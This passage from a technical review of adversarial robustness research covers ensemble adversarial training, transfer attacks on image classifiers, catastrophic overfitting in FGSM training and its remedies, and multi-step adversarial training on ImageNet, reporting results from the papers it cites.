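| Inception v3 | Own and three other networks' | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Own only | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Own and two other networks' | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

For Inception ResNet v2, the worst transferred error fell from 34.5% to 27.0%, while clean error rose by only 0.4 points. The worst attack added 6.8 points to the clean error rate, down from 14.7. Inception v3 also improved, but its clean error rose more.

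Adding a third outside network to the Inception v3 training made almost no difference to error under transferred attacks, but it raised error under Inception v3's own step l.l. attack from 30.0% to 43.3%, because fewer of the training perturbations came from Inception v3 itself. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the benefit came mainly from separating the attack from the model being trained, and only marginally from the variety of sources.

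Gradient masking also decreased. Step l.l. reached 13% and 18% of the best loss found on the two Inception v3 versions, compared with 7% on the 2016 network. On Inception ResNet v2, the figure was 14% instead of 8%. Two gradient steps were again more damaging than a random step followed by one gradient step.

A count of adversarial directions showed a similar change. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier counted perpendicular directions under an L2 limit, and they extended the method to L∞. They built k perpendicular perturbations, each of which changes every pixel value by ε and should raise a linear loss 1/√k times as much as FGSM does, or a tenth as much at the maximum k of 100. They then counted how many fooled the network on each of 500 correctly classified images.

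On the normal Inception v3, more than 50 directions succeeded for 30% of the images. On the 2016 network, at ε = 10 and above, no direction succeeded for about 80% of images, and at least 90 succeeded for most of the rest. Because the method builds its directions from the gradient, it is unclear from the count alone whether the 80% were safe or just had misleading gradients. After ensemble adversarial training, only a small fraction of images had many adversarial directions, and the transfer tests suggest that this improvement was real.

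None of this made the networks robust to white-box attackers. Their error under the iterative least-likely and random-step attacks was about the same as the 2016 network's.

Tramèr and colleagues also proved a conditional guarantee for future black-box attacks. Suppose a network has trained on N adversarial images from a fixed set of attacks. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average loss under a new attack differs from its average training loss by at most

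D + 2C + O(√(ln(1/δ) / N)).

C measures how flexible the family of networks is and shrinks to zero as N grows. D measures how different the new attack is from the old ones. For each old attack, we find the two classifiers in the family whose rate of agreement changes most between that attack's images and the new attack's. D is the average of these changes over the old attacks. More training data cannot reduce D, so the guarantee is only useful against attacks that resemble those used in training.

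### The NIPS 2017 competition

An open competition at the 2017 NIPS conference soon tested the method. Teams submitted attacks and defences as programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence, varying ε between 4/255 and 16/255. Attacks could not query the defences.

The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 ranked first among 70 defences in the first development round. It classified 95.3% of the adversarial images correctly, while the runner-up classified 89.9% correctly. These scores are not comparable with the error rates above because the images were selected to be easy, and the network had 97.9% accuracy on them without any attack.

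Tramèr and colleagues then released the network, so attackers could compute gradients on it directly. The team that won both attack tracks included it among its source networks, along with the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 versions. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* lists the network, by then a baseline, in 56th place in the final round, which had 5,000 new images, 156 attacks and 107 defences. The table compares it with some of the other entries, several of which incorporated it.

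| Defence | Rank | Accuracy over all attacks | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained denoiser that removes perturbations | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding, then the ensemble-trained network | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Median filter, then several adversarially trained networks | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Random changes to the image, then the ensemble-trained network | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
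| Ensemble-trained network alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The contest ranked defences by their average accuracy over all attacks, including weak ones. The denoiser won, although one attack reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. The entry in 24th place had by far the highest worst-case accuracy. It combined the ensemble-trained network with random changes that attackers could not predict, and its accuracy stayed above 50% even against attacks aimed at the released network. Without such changes, the network's accuracy under the worst attack was 1.9%, which is consistent with its weakness to white-box attacks.

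### Iterative attacks between networks trained the same way

Kurakin and colleagues had measured the transfer of iterative attacks only between normally trained networks. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay also used adversarially trained networks as sources. They trained 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, either normally or with step l.l., and attacked each with adversarial images from a network initialized with different random weights. The table gives the target's accuracy on these images at ε = 16, so lower figures mean better transfer.

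| Target | FGSM from normal source | FGSM from adversarially trained source | Iterative from normal source | Iterative from adversarially trained source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16.2% | 31.6% | 2.7% | 60.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 66.7% | 82.7% | 55.8% | 28.5% |

Iterative attacks transferred well between two networks trained the same way, but much less well between networks trained differently. An attacker who knows that the target used one-step adversarial training can train a similar network, generate adversarial examples on it, and use them against the target. These examples cut the target's accuracy to 28.5%, compared with 55.8% for examples from an undefended network. The perturbations from two adversarially trained networks also resembled each other more closely.

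The columns for the adversarially trained source show gradient masking. One FGSM step on that network produced the weakest attack on another adversarially trained network, leaving 82.7% accuracy, while many small steps produced the strongest. The source network shared weaknesses with others, but the gradient at the clean image did not point toward them.

The effect was weaker in deeper networks. A 110-layer network trained on step l.l. examples kept 73.2% accuracy against iterative attacks from another network trained the same way, and 70.5% against those from an undefended network. Attacks from ensemble-trained networks reduced its accuracy to 27.9%. They also reduced the accuracy of another ensemble-trained network to 55.8%, while attacks from an undefended network left it at 77.9%. Na and colleagues suggest that training on varied perturbations makes a network's weaknesses more general.

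They used this finding to design a defence, cascade adversarial training, which adds iterative adversarial images computed on an already defended network to the usual one-step images. For the 110-layer network, the lowest accuracy on images transferred from seven source networks rose from 27.9% to 56.4%. Ensemble adversarial training did almost as well, at 54.7%. All three networks remained weak against a white-box iterative attack at ε = 4, with accuracy of 9.2% after ordinary one-step training, 21.1% after ensemble training and 33.4% after cascade training.

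On ImageNet the evidence is mixed. Tramèr and colleagues reported that one of their ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks resisted perturbations from the other. In the NIPS competition, however, Sangxia Huang attacked seven networks at once, two of them adversarially trained, and fooled the same two Inception v3 networks on 62.8% and 58.1% of images at ε = 16/255. Huang did not report results without the adversarially trained sources, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

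Another competitor, Yerkebulan Berdibekov, found the same separation between undefended and adversarially trained networks as Na and colleagues. An undefended Inception v4 misclassified 80.6% of the images made on seven undefended networks, but only 21.9% of those made on four adversarially trained networks.

### Later attacks on the ensemble-trained networks

Attackers eventually broke through without using any defended source. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, observed that defended networks base their answers on different parts of an image than normal networks do. A perturbation fitted closely to the regions that matter to a normal network may therefore miss the ones that matter to a defended network. Their attack looks for a perturbation that still works when the image shifts by a few pixels,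 by maximising

Σ w_ij · J(T_ij(X′), y),

where T_ij shifts the image by i pixels one way and j the other, and the weights w_ij are smaller for longer shifts.

Shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction would require 225 gradients per step. Dong, Pang and colleagues avoided this by assuming that a convolutional network responds almost identically to a slightly shifted image. The gradient for a shifted copy is then roughly the original gradient, shifted back. Averaging all of these amounts to blurring a single gradient with a 15 × 15 grid of weights W:

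Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ + α · sign(W ∗ ∇J(Xₖ, y)).

The table shows how often attacks computed jointly on four undefended networks fooled the three ensemble-trained networks, at ε = 16 on the 1,000 competition development images. The two Inception v3 columns differ in the number of outside networks used in training.

| Attack | Inception v3 (two) | Inception v3 (three) | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
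| FGSM | 27.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
| FGSM with blurred gradient | 39.1% | 38.8% | 31.6% |
| Momentum | 50.5% | 48.3% | 32.8% |
| Momentum with blurred gradient | 76.4% | 74.4% | 69.6% |
| Random resizing | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| Random resizing with blurred gradient | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |

FGSM was the most damaging transferred attack in the original evaluation, and here it fooled the strongest network on 13.4% of images. Adding momentum more than doubled that rate, and blurring the momentum attack's gradient more than doubled it again. The best combination reached 78.0%. Even with a single source model, Inception v3, blurring raised plain FGSM's success rate against this network from 7.0% to 22.3%.

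Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged the change in a note added to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* in April 2020. By then, an attack that exploits a ResNet's skip connections, which carry signals past some layers, had cut their best network's accuracy to 22% at ε = 16/255. They maintained that their training still made networks harder to attack than normal training, but wrote that multi-step adversarial training had superseded it. They also changed the abstract's claim of "strong robustness" to black-box attacks to "stronger robustness".

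*Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) reports success rates of 89.5%, 90.0% and 82.5% on the same three networks, in the table's order. The images were computed on only two undefended networks, Inception v3 and Inception v4. The conditional guarantee of 2017 did not rule out these results, because it covers only new attacks similar to the one-step attacks used in training.

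## Catastrophic overfitting and what networks read in the perturbation

As Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) recount in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Wong, Rice and Kolter observed in 2020 that networks trained on images from FGSM, a one-step attack, at first became more robust to iterative attacks too. Later in training, the networks lost all of that robustness within a few updates. They still resisted FGSM, so training accuracy did not reveal the loss. This collapse became known as catastrophic overfitting.

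Kurakin and colleagues reported results against iterative attacks only for fully trained networks, so it is unclear whether their 2016 network was ever robust to them earlier in training. Still, both label leaking and catastrophic overfitting raise the question of why a network would resist FGSM but not PGD. It may have learned to use the label hidden in the perturbation, or its gradient may just have stopped producing harmful perturbations.

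### The collapse batch by batch

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Pan repeated the training, saving the network every 25 batches, and found that the fall took about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch.

The table shows what changed over the 100 batches around the collapse.

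| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

In runs that Pan measured more finely, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped, giving a short warning. About 16% of the images that had resisted PGD became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image, and the network had classified most of these correctly by a small margin. Images became vulnerable in a similar order in a second training run.

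Pan also compared the network's current weights w with a running average w̄ of its recent weights. The average kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. Pan then tested networks on the straight line between the two,

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄),

from α = 0 (the average) to α = 1 (the current weights). After the collapse, moving along this line destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and was no lower at the collapsed end. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that the training loss hardly registers, so training does nothing to bring them back.

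### The case for a harmless attack

In Pan's account, FGSM is a "no-op" by the end of the collapse. Its perturbation no longer does any damage, so the network is in effect training on clean images. This would explain why clean accuracy rises as robustness disappears. It also fits the cosine of zero, since the FGSM step no longer points close to the harmful direction that PGD finds.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* offered a related explanation for label leaking in 2017. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay measured the correlation between the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at its FGSM version for 128 CIFAR-10 test images. In a 20-layer ResNet trained on step l.l. images, the average correlation turned slightly negative for ε between 1 and 3. Where the correlation is negative, going further in the FGSM direction tends to lower the loss, so a longer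 step can do less harm than a shorter one.

Na and colleagues also saw apparent leaking in a network trained with an attack that never uses the true label. A 110-layer ResNet trained on step l.l. images had 92.3% accuracy on clean images and 95.2% on FGSM images at ε = 16. They therefore argue that leaking is a natural result of one-step adversarial training. They found that the gradients at step l.l. and FGSM images remain similar, which would explain why training on one attack changes the network's response to the other.

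The correlations explain this result in part. They are negative only over a narrow range of small ε, while the surplus over clean accuracy appeared at ε = 16. At ε = 2, FGSM still lowered the larger network's accuracy to 86.0%. The surplus also appeared only when the test attack used the true label, which the perturbation could then carry. When Na and colleagues tested the same network at ε = 16 with step l.l., which, like the training attack, doesn't use the true label, its accuracy was 90.7%, slightly below its clean accuracy.

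### Why a harmless attack is not enough

If a perturbation changed no predictions, accuracy under attack would equal clean accuracy. For accuracy under attack to be higher, the perturbation must correct more predictions than it makes wrong.

*Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a collapsed ResNet-18 with 75.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 99.3% on FGSM images at ε = 8/255. FGSM must have corrected at least 97% of the network's mistakes, since the error rate fell from 24.1% to 0.7%. The perturbation must therefore be related to the label, because with ten classes a random change of answer is seldom correct.

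Not every collapsed network shows such a surplus. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained networks at ε = 16/255 using FGSM with a random start. After the collapse, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had 80.8% accuracy on clean images and 76.6% under FGSM, while one trained on CIFAR-100 had 39.4% on clean images and 47.4% under FGSM. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of both to zero. If FGSM had become nearly harmless, that could explain the CIFAR-10 result, but not why accuracy on CIFAR-100 was higher under attack than on clean images.

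### FGSM images with random labels

He and colleagues tested more directly whether networks use the label. They gave each image a random label r, computed the FGSM perturbation as if r were the true label, and counted how often the network classified the altered image as r. If the perturbation had no effect, the network would still classify the visible object, whose class matches a random label 10% of the time. If FGSM worked as intended, the rate would be below 10%, because the attack pushes the image away from r.

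After the collapse, the network gave training images the random label up to about 40% of the time at ε = 8/255 and more than 90% of the time at ε = 16/255. He and colleagues report similar results on test images.

Some of these matches are coincidences, since one random label in ten is also the true one. If the network gets nearly all of those images right, they account for about 10 of the 40 points at ε = 8/255, and the network gave the assigned label on about a third of the other images. At ε = 16/255, the same calculation gives almost nine in ten. The network therefore usually follows the visible content when the perturbation is smaller, but nearly always follows the larger perturbation.

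The random-label test shows that the collapsed network's prediction depends on the label used to compute the perturbation. We would not expect this if FGSM had merely stopped working.

Clean accuracy also suggests that the network is not in effect training on clean images. If it were, its clean accuracy should approach that of an ordinary network, whatever the value of ε. Ortiz-Jimenez et al. report 85.6% for a CIFAR-10 network that collapsed at ε = 8/255 but only 76.3% for one that collapsed at 16/255. He et al. argue that a network relying on strong perturbations learns less from the images themselves, so it does worse without the perturbations.

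### Removing one channel

He and colleagues also looked for the part of the network that responds to the perturbation. In the first layer of the collapsed ResNet-18, a few of the 64 channels (the outputs of the layer's convolutional filters) varied much more across images than before the collapse, while many others hardly varied. The researchers removed the channel that varied most.

| Network | Clean accuracy, before → after removal | FGSM accuracy, before → after removal |
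|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.9% → 76.3% | 99.3% → 13.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 79.2% → 68.8% | 99.5% → 7.1% |

In the ResNet-18, one channel produced nearly all of the apparent resistance to FGSM and contributed nothing to clean accuracy. FGSM resistance and clean accuracy were less separate in the WideResNet, whose first layer has only 16 channels, so each one matters more. Removing a channel from a WideResNet that had not collapsed lowered accuracy by about 20 points on both clean and FGSM images.

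This test is weaker evidence for label use than the random labels are. Removing a channel also changes the gradient, so an FGSM attack computed on the smaller network might succeed just because that network's gradient is informative again. Accuracy under PGD stayed near zero, so the removal did not restore robustness. When He and colleagues continued training without the channel, robustness soon returned, but the network eventually collapsed again.

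A single channel may be enough to exploit the perturbation, but the weakness to PGD is spread through the network. Pan found no comparably small part of the network behind the loss of robustness. Restoring the earlier weights in the layers that held the top 20% of the weight change raised accuracy under PGD only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

### How the two accounts fit together

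He and colleagues took one test image and computed ten FGSM perturbations, one for each class, on the network trained at ε = 16/255. They then gradually increased the step size. Short steps made the network misclassify the image, but as the step approached ε, each perturbation made the network predict the class used to compute it.

The one-dimensional classifier described earlier behaves the same way, except that here every class has such a curve. If the score of the class whose label the attacker used is about the same after the full step as at the start, the attack has little effect. If the score is higher, the network is more likely to give that label.

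A sharply curved loss surface could thus produce both effects, which would differ only in degree. That would explain why some collapsed networks are less accurate under FGSM than on clean images while others are far more accurate. It would also explain how a network trained with step l.l. can respond to true labels at test time, because its gradients for the two attacks are so similar.

It is less certain whether label use causes the collapse or follows it. He et al. regard it as a main cause, because it gives the network an easy way to lower its training loss. But in their experiments, the share of random labels that the network predicted rose gradually with further training, whereas robustness disappeared suddenly. Pan found that the training loss was no lower just after the collapse, which also counts against their explanation. It seems more likely that FGSM perturbations first become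 harmless, and that the network then learns to exploit the label information they still contain.

The two studies cannot settle this. Pan tracked the attack's direction batch by batch but did not test random labels, and He and colleagues tested them only once per epoch. Unlike Pan, He and colleagues also switched off weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, to make the collapse happen reliably.

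### Label information that carries over to other images

*Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025) reports that, after the collapse, adding label information from certain images to other images makes the network much more likely to give the intended label. This is evidence that the perturbation can contain a pattern that stands for the class on any image, rather than one that reveals the label only in combination with the image it was made for.

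Zhao and colleagues compare catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a small trigger pattern to some training images so that the trained network assigns any image with the trigger to a chosen class. A related technique makes a dataset "unlearnable" by adding such patterns to every image without changing the labels. A network trained on these images learns the patterns and does badly on clean photographs. Zhao and colleagues describe catastrophic overfitting as a milder version of this, in which FGSM supplies the pattern and the network still learns something from the images.

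They tested for class-wide patterns by keeping a running average of the FGSM directions for each class and adding a term to the training loss that pushed new perturbations away from their class average. At ε = 16/255, this prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with both network designs they tried. The ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 finished with 14.8% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of zero. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because several penalties unrelated to class patterns also prevent the collapse.

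Another measurement by Zhao and colleagues seems to contradict the idea. They compared the distributions of perturbation directions for different CIFAR-10 classes. Early in training, while the network was stable, the classes were clearly separate. After the collapse, they overlapped completely, with a measured distance of zero. If the perturbations for cats and ships look alike, it is hard to see how the network could use them to tell the classes apart.

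Zhao and colleagues answer that, at least in one of their two training methods, most of the perturbation no longer depends on class and the trigger is only a small part of it, which a comparison of whole perturbations could easily miss. Alternatively, the network could respond to the label without any pattern common to the class, because the label enters FGSM through the gradient of one class's score, and that gradient differs from image to image. The transfer result shows that some of the information is shared, but it holds only for certain source images, so both explanations may be partly right.

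Zhao and colleagues also tested a prediction based on the backdoor comparison. Collapsed networks had a few weights far from the average for their layer, and penalizing these outliers prevented the collapse. If unlearnable data work in a similar way, the same penalty should help networks trained on them. On CIFAR-10 images with class-wide patterns of up to 4/255, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 17.5% to 86.7%. With patterns of up to 8/255, accuracy reached only 46.6%, compared with 86.3% for adversarial training, so the comparison works best when the trigger is weak.

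### Why the loss surface bends

None of this explains why the loss surface becomes so curved in the first place. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for a cause in the data by trying to bring on the collapse deliberately. They added an artificial pattern to every image,

X̃ = X + β · v(y),

where v(y) is a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s for class y, and β is its strength. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on these images with FGSM at ε = 4/255 and 6/255, values at which the original images cause no collapse. The result depended on the strength of the pattern.

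- When β was much smaller than ε, the network ignored the pattern and behaved as it did on the original images.
- When β was much larger than ε, the network relied on the pattern alone. This was a robust solution, since the attacker could not change pixels enough to erase the pattern.
- When β was close to ε, training collapsed and accuracy under PGD fell to zero.

In the last case, the pattern is enough to classify clean images perfectly, but an attacker can largely cancel it. A robust network must combine it with the real content of the image, which is harder to learn. To see which information the networks used, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested them on images without the pattern and on images with another class's pattern. Before the collapse, the FGSM-trained network used both the pattern and the content, as a PGD-trained network did. Afterwards it used only the pattern, as a network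 with ordinary training did.

They propose that combining the two kinds of feature forces the network to become more non-linear. Early in training, the curvature of the loss rose steeply under both FGSM and PGD. It then levelled off under PGD, whose later steps can follow a curved surface, but kept rising under FGSM and ended about 100 times as high. At that point FGSM no longer found harmful perturbations, and the network could go back to using the easy pattern.

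A control experiment supports this. The researchers removed any component of the photographs that overlapped with the artificial patterns, so that a network could use the patterns robustly without combining them with anything else. Curvature stayed low, and training did not collapse at any of the settings they had used before.

The account resembles Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of transfer, in which networks prefer useful but fragile features. It is less certain that such features cause the collapse on ordinary photographs, where nobody can list them in advance. Curvature did follow the same course on unmodified CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Filtering fine detail out of the images also prevented the collapse at that ε and raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 47.0%, but the filter failed at 16/255.

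Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe the FGSM perturbations after the collapse as pointing in "meaningless directions". The perturbations no longer resembled the artificial patterns, even though the network relied on those patterns, and they consisted increasingly of fine detail. A study by He and colleagues found that the channels that dominated after the collapse pick out fine detail. The perturbations may be useless for finding the network's weaknesses but still contain information it can use to identify the label the attack used.

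### Cures

Wong, Rice and Kolter's own remedy was to begin FGSM at a random point. The trainer draws noise η between −ε and ε for every pixel value and computes

X′ = X + Clip(η + ε · sign(∇J(X + η, y))),

where Clip here limits each change to ε. Random starts delay the collapse more than they prevent it, since training still collapses at larger ε. Nobody has fully explained why they help. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues recount that one early theory blamed FGSM for always changing pixels by the full ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ruled this out by training on PGD images with every change pushed to ±ε, which caused no collapse. They suggested that random starts help by making perturbations smaller on average, but de Jorge and colleagues later prevented the collapse with larger ones.

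De Jorge and colleagues' method, N-FGSM, draws the noise from a wider range and leaves out the clipping. It needs no more gradients than FGSM with a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, acts on curvature directly by adding a penalty proportional to

1 − cos(∇J(X, y), ∇J(X + η, y)).

The penalty is zero when the gradients at the clean image and at a randomly shifted copy point in the same direction. He et al. found that aligning the gradient at the clean image with the one at the FGSM image instead did not prevent the collapse, perhaps because the FGSM image already contains the label information.

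LIET, the method from the 2025 work on label transfer, is meant to remove that information. It computes one pattern per class on a plain grey image, then randomly adds the pattern to or subtracts it from each training image before running FGSM. It also smooths the training labels unevenly, so that training rewards the network less for identifying an exact label.

Pan instead resets the weights. The training program keeps the running average

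w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w,

which covers roughly the last 2,000 batches and so is slow to follow a sudden drift. After each epoch it measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If this falls more than 8 points below its best value, the program replaces the current weights with the average.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty training methods using the same networks and settings. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 and the training time on CIFAR-10. The reset figures come from Pan, who followed the same protocol. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced dataset with 200 classes and 64 × 64 pixel images.

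| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 |
| Random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 |
| Stronger noise (N-FGSM) | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 32 |
| Gradient alignment (GradAlign) | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 |
| Label information removal (LIET) | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 |
| Reset to averaged weights | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 63 |
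| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here because the benchmark averages the weights for every fast method and keeps the checkpoint that did best against PGD, which usually comes from before the collapse. Results for random starts on CIFAR-10 vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Stronger noise gives better and more consistent results in the same time. Gradient alignment brings almost no further improvement on CIFAR-10 and takes about three times as long.

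The reset accounts for only part of the scores in its row. Pan applied it to a new training method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet the reset never took place, so those scores come from the training method alone. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs without the reset collapsed to about 7.5%, and none of the four runs with it did. Pan points out that four successful runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

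The reset also has to happen early enough. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10 points, the reset came an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and accuracy ended at 7.94%. For the same reason, the reset cannot fix plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights and accuracy reached only 38.34%.

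Most methods for preventing catastrophic overfitting become less reliable as ε grows. In Zhao et al.'s CIFAR-10 tests at ε = 16/255, training with either random starts or gradient alignment collapsed in all three runs. Training with their penalty on outlying weights was stable in all three. It reached 15.7% accuracy under AutoAttack when they combined the penalty with random starts, and 22.2% when they combined it with a method that starts from earlier perturbations. He et al. found that training at ε = 16/255 collapsed even with a much stronger starting perturbation, found by seven steps of PGD.

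Even training on iterative attacks can lead to catastrophic overfitting if the steps are too long. At ε = 16/255, He and colleagues found that adding steps did not prevent it when the step size was 12/255 or more.

### What researchers have checked on ImageNet

The collapse also happens on full ImageNet. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) compares four training methods on a ResNet-50 initialized with ordinary ImageNet weights and then adversarially trained for 15 epochs. The table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, at the ε used in training. The first three rows come from the paper that introduced N-FGSM.

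| Training method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 38.21% | 25.86% | 0.08% |
| Random start | 36.86% | 25.12% | 16.49% |
| Stronger noise | 38.07% | 26.28% | 17.12% |
| Adaptive norm | 37.94% | 28.35% | 19.79% |

Plain FGSM worked as well as the others up to ε = 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet tests, and failed completely at 6/255. Its clean accuracy was almost the same at both values, 48.50% and 48.55%, so testing on clean images would not have revealed the failure. Random starts were enough to prevent it here, but the table covers only values well below the ε = 16/255 used in 2016, and on small images random starts fail at that ε.

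The last row is Mehouachi and Jabari's own method, which follows from another account of the collapse. They measure how many pixel values contribute meaningfully to a gradient g with the ratio

(Σ|gᵢ|)² / Σgᵢ²,

which is 1 if the gradient lies in a single value and equals the number of values if all contribute equally. On CIFAR-10 this ratio drops sharply when the collapse begins. FGSM changes every value by the same amount, so it follows a concentrated gradient poorly. Their method makes the changes less equal when the gradient is concentrated, without adding noise. Its lead in the table needs some caution, since the competing results come from another group's experiments.

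Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated their artificial-pattern experiment on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at ε = 4/255. They again caused a collapse, but the networks seemed robust when tested with PGD, and only AutoAttack revealed it. On the smaller datasets, the two attacks had agreed. A PGD test could therefore miss a collapse on larger images, at least when the training data contain an artificial pattern.

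The experiments that distinguish a harmless attack from label use were all done on small images. CIFAR-10 was the dataset for the random-label and channel tests by He and colleagues, the gradient correlations measured by Na and colleagues, Pan's weight measurements, and Zhao and colleagues' comparison of perturbation directions.

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues reported that their FGSM-trained ImageNet network was more accurate under FGSM than on clean images. An attack that was merely harmless would not have raised accuracy above the clean level. It is not known how strongly the network relied on label information in the perturbation. A random-label test would measure this, and with 1,000 classes only about 0.1% of answers would match the random label by chance.

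## Multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet and its limits

One-step adversarial training fails when the network makes a single gradient uninformative, or infers the label from the perturbation, but remains vulnerable to better attacks. Training on iterative attacks makes both shortcuts much harder. A 2016 attempt to do this on ImageNet failed. The method has worked there since 2018, but it protects mainly against small changes of one kind.

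### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as

min over θ of E[max over δ of J(θ, X + δ, y)].

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation δ that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average. If this average loss is close to zero, no permitted perturbation fools the network, whatever attack produced it.

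Training alternates between the two problems. For each batch, the program runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights as if the altered images were ordinary training images. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, supports this because it implies that the loss gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction in which changing the weights lowers the worst loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but ReLU units put kinks in the loss and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training.

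PGD avoids most of the one-step failures because it recomputes the gradient after every step. If a network has learned a loss that curves sharply near the clean image, the first step may go in a poor direction, but later steps start from different points and can correct it. The random start also changes an image's perturbation each time the image appears in training, so the network has less of a fixed pattern to exploit. Mądry and colleagues found some harmful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the clean image, a direction FGSM never takes. Iterative training can still collapse if its steps are too long.

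Their CIFAR-10 network shows few signs of gradient masking. At ε = 8, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, so it fell gradually as steps were added. Accuracy was 64.2% under seven-step attacks transferred from a separately trained copy and 86.0% under those from a normally trained copy. The white-box attacks did more damage than the transferred ones, as expected when the network's own gradient is informative. On the 2016 ImageNet network, by contrast, transferred images did more damage than the white-box one-step attack.

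Multi-step adversarial training also needs a large enough network. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks on PGD images, they gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn the task from clean images. A boundary that keeps a whole neighbourhood of each image on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the images.

### The cost of k attack steps

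Ordinary training needs one forward pass to compute the loss on a batch and one backward pass to compute the gradient for the weights. Each attack step adds another forward pass, and another backward pass to compute the gradient for the pixels. Training with k attack steps on every image therefore takes k + 1 times the computation of ordinary training. If the program attacks only a share s of the batch, the factor is 1 + sk.

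Training on fully adversarial batches with a k-step attack takes k + 1 times the computation of ordinary training, so one step doubles it, three steps quadruple it and thirty steps multiply it by 31. Researchers often round the factor to k, which makes little difference for long attacks but understates the computation for short ones.

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) describes an earlier method, "free" adversarial training, which reduces computation by using each backward pass to compute gradients for both the pixels and the weights. The method repeats each batch m times, updating the perturbation and the weights each time, and divides the number of epochs by m. Total computation is then about the same as for ordinary training with the original number of epochs.

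### Adversarial logit pairing

The first large improvement reported on ImageNet did not last. In 2018, after PGD training alone had left Inception v3 with only 3.9% accuracy under attack, Kannan and colleagues added a penalty for any difference between the network's logits on an image and on its attacked version:

J + λ · (1/m) · Σ L(z(Xᵢ), z(X′ᵢ)).

J is the usual adversarial training loss, z gives the logits, L measures the distance between two sets of logits, m is the number of image pairs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary adversarial training rewards the network for giving both versions of an image the same label, but doesn't teach it that the two are more alike than any other two pictures of that class.

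Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% top-1 accuracy at ε = 16/255 with this method, called adversarial logit pairing. Training took about six days on 53 machines. On ImageNet, they used only targeted attacks of at most ten steps, to avoid counting swaps between similar dog breeds as successful attacks.

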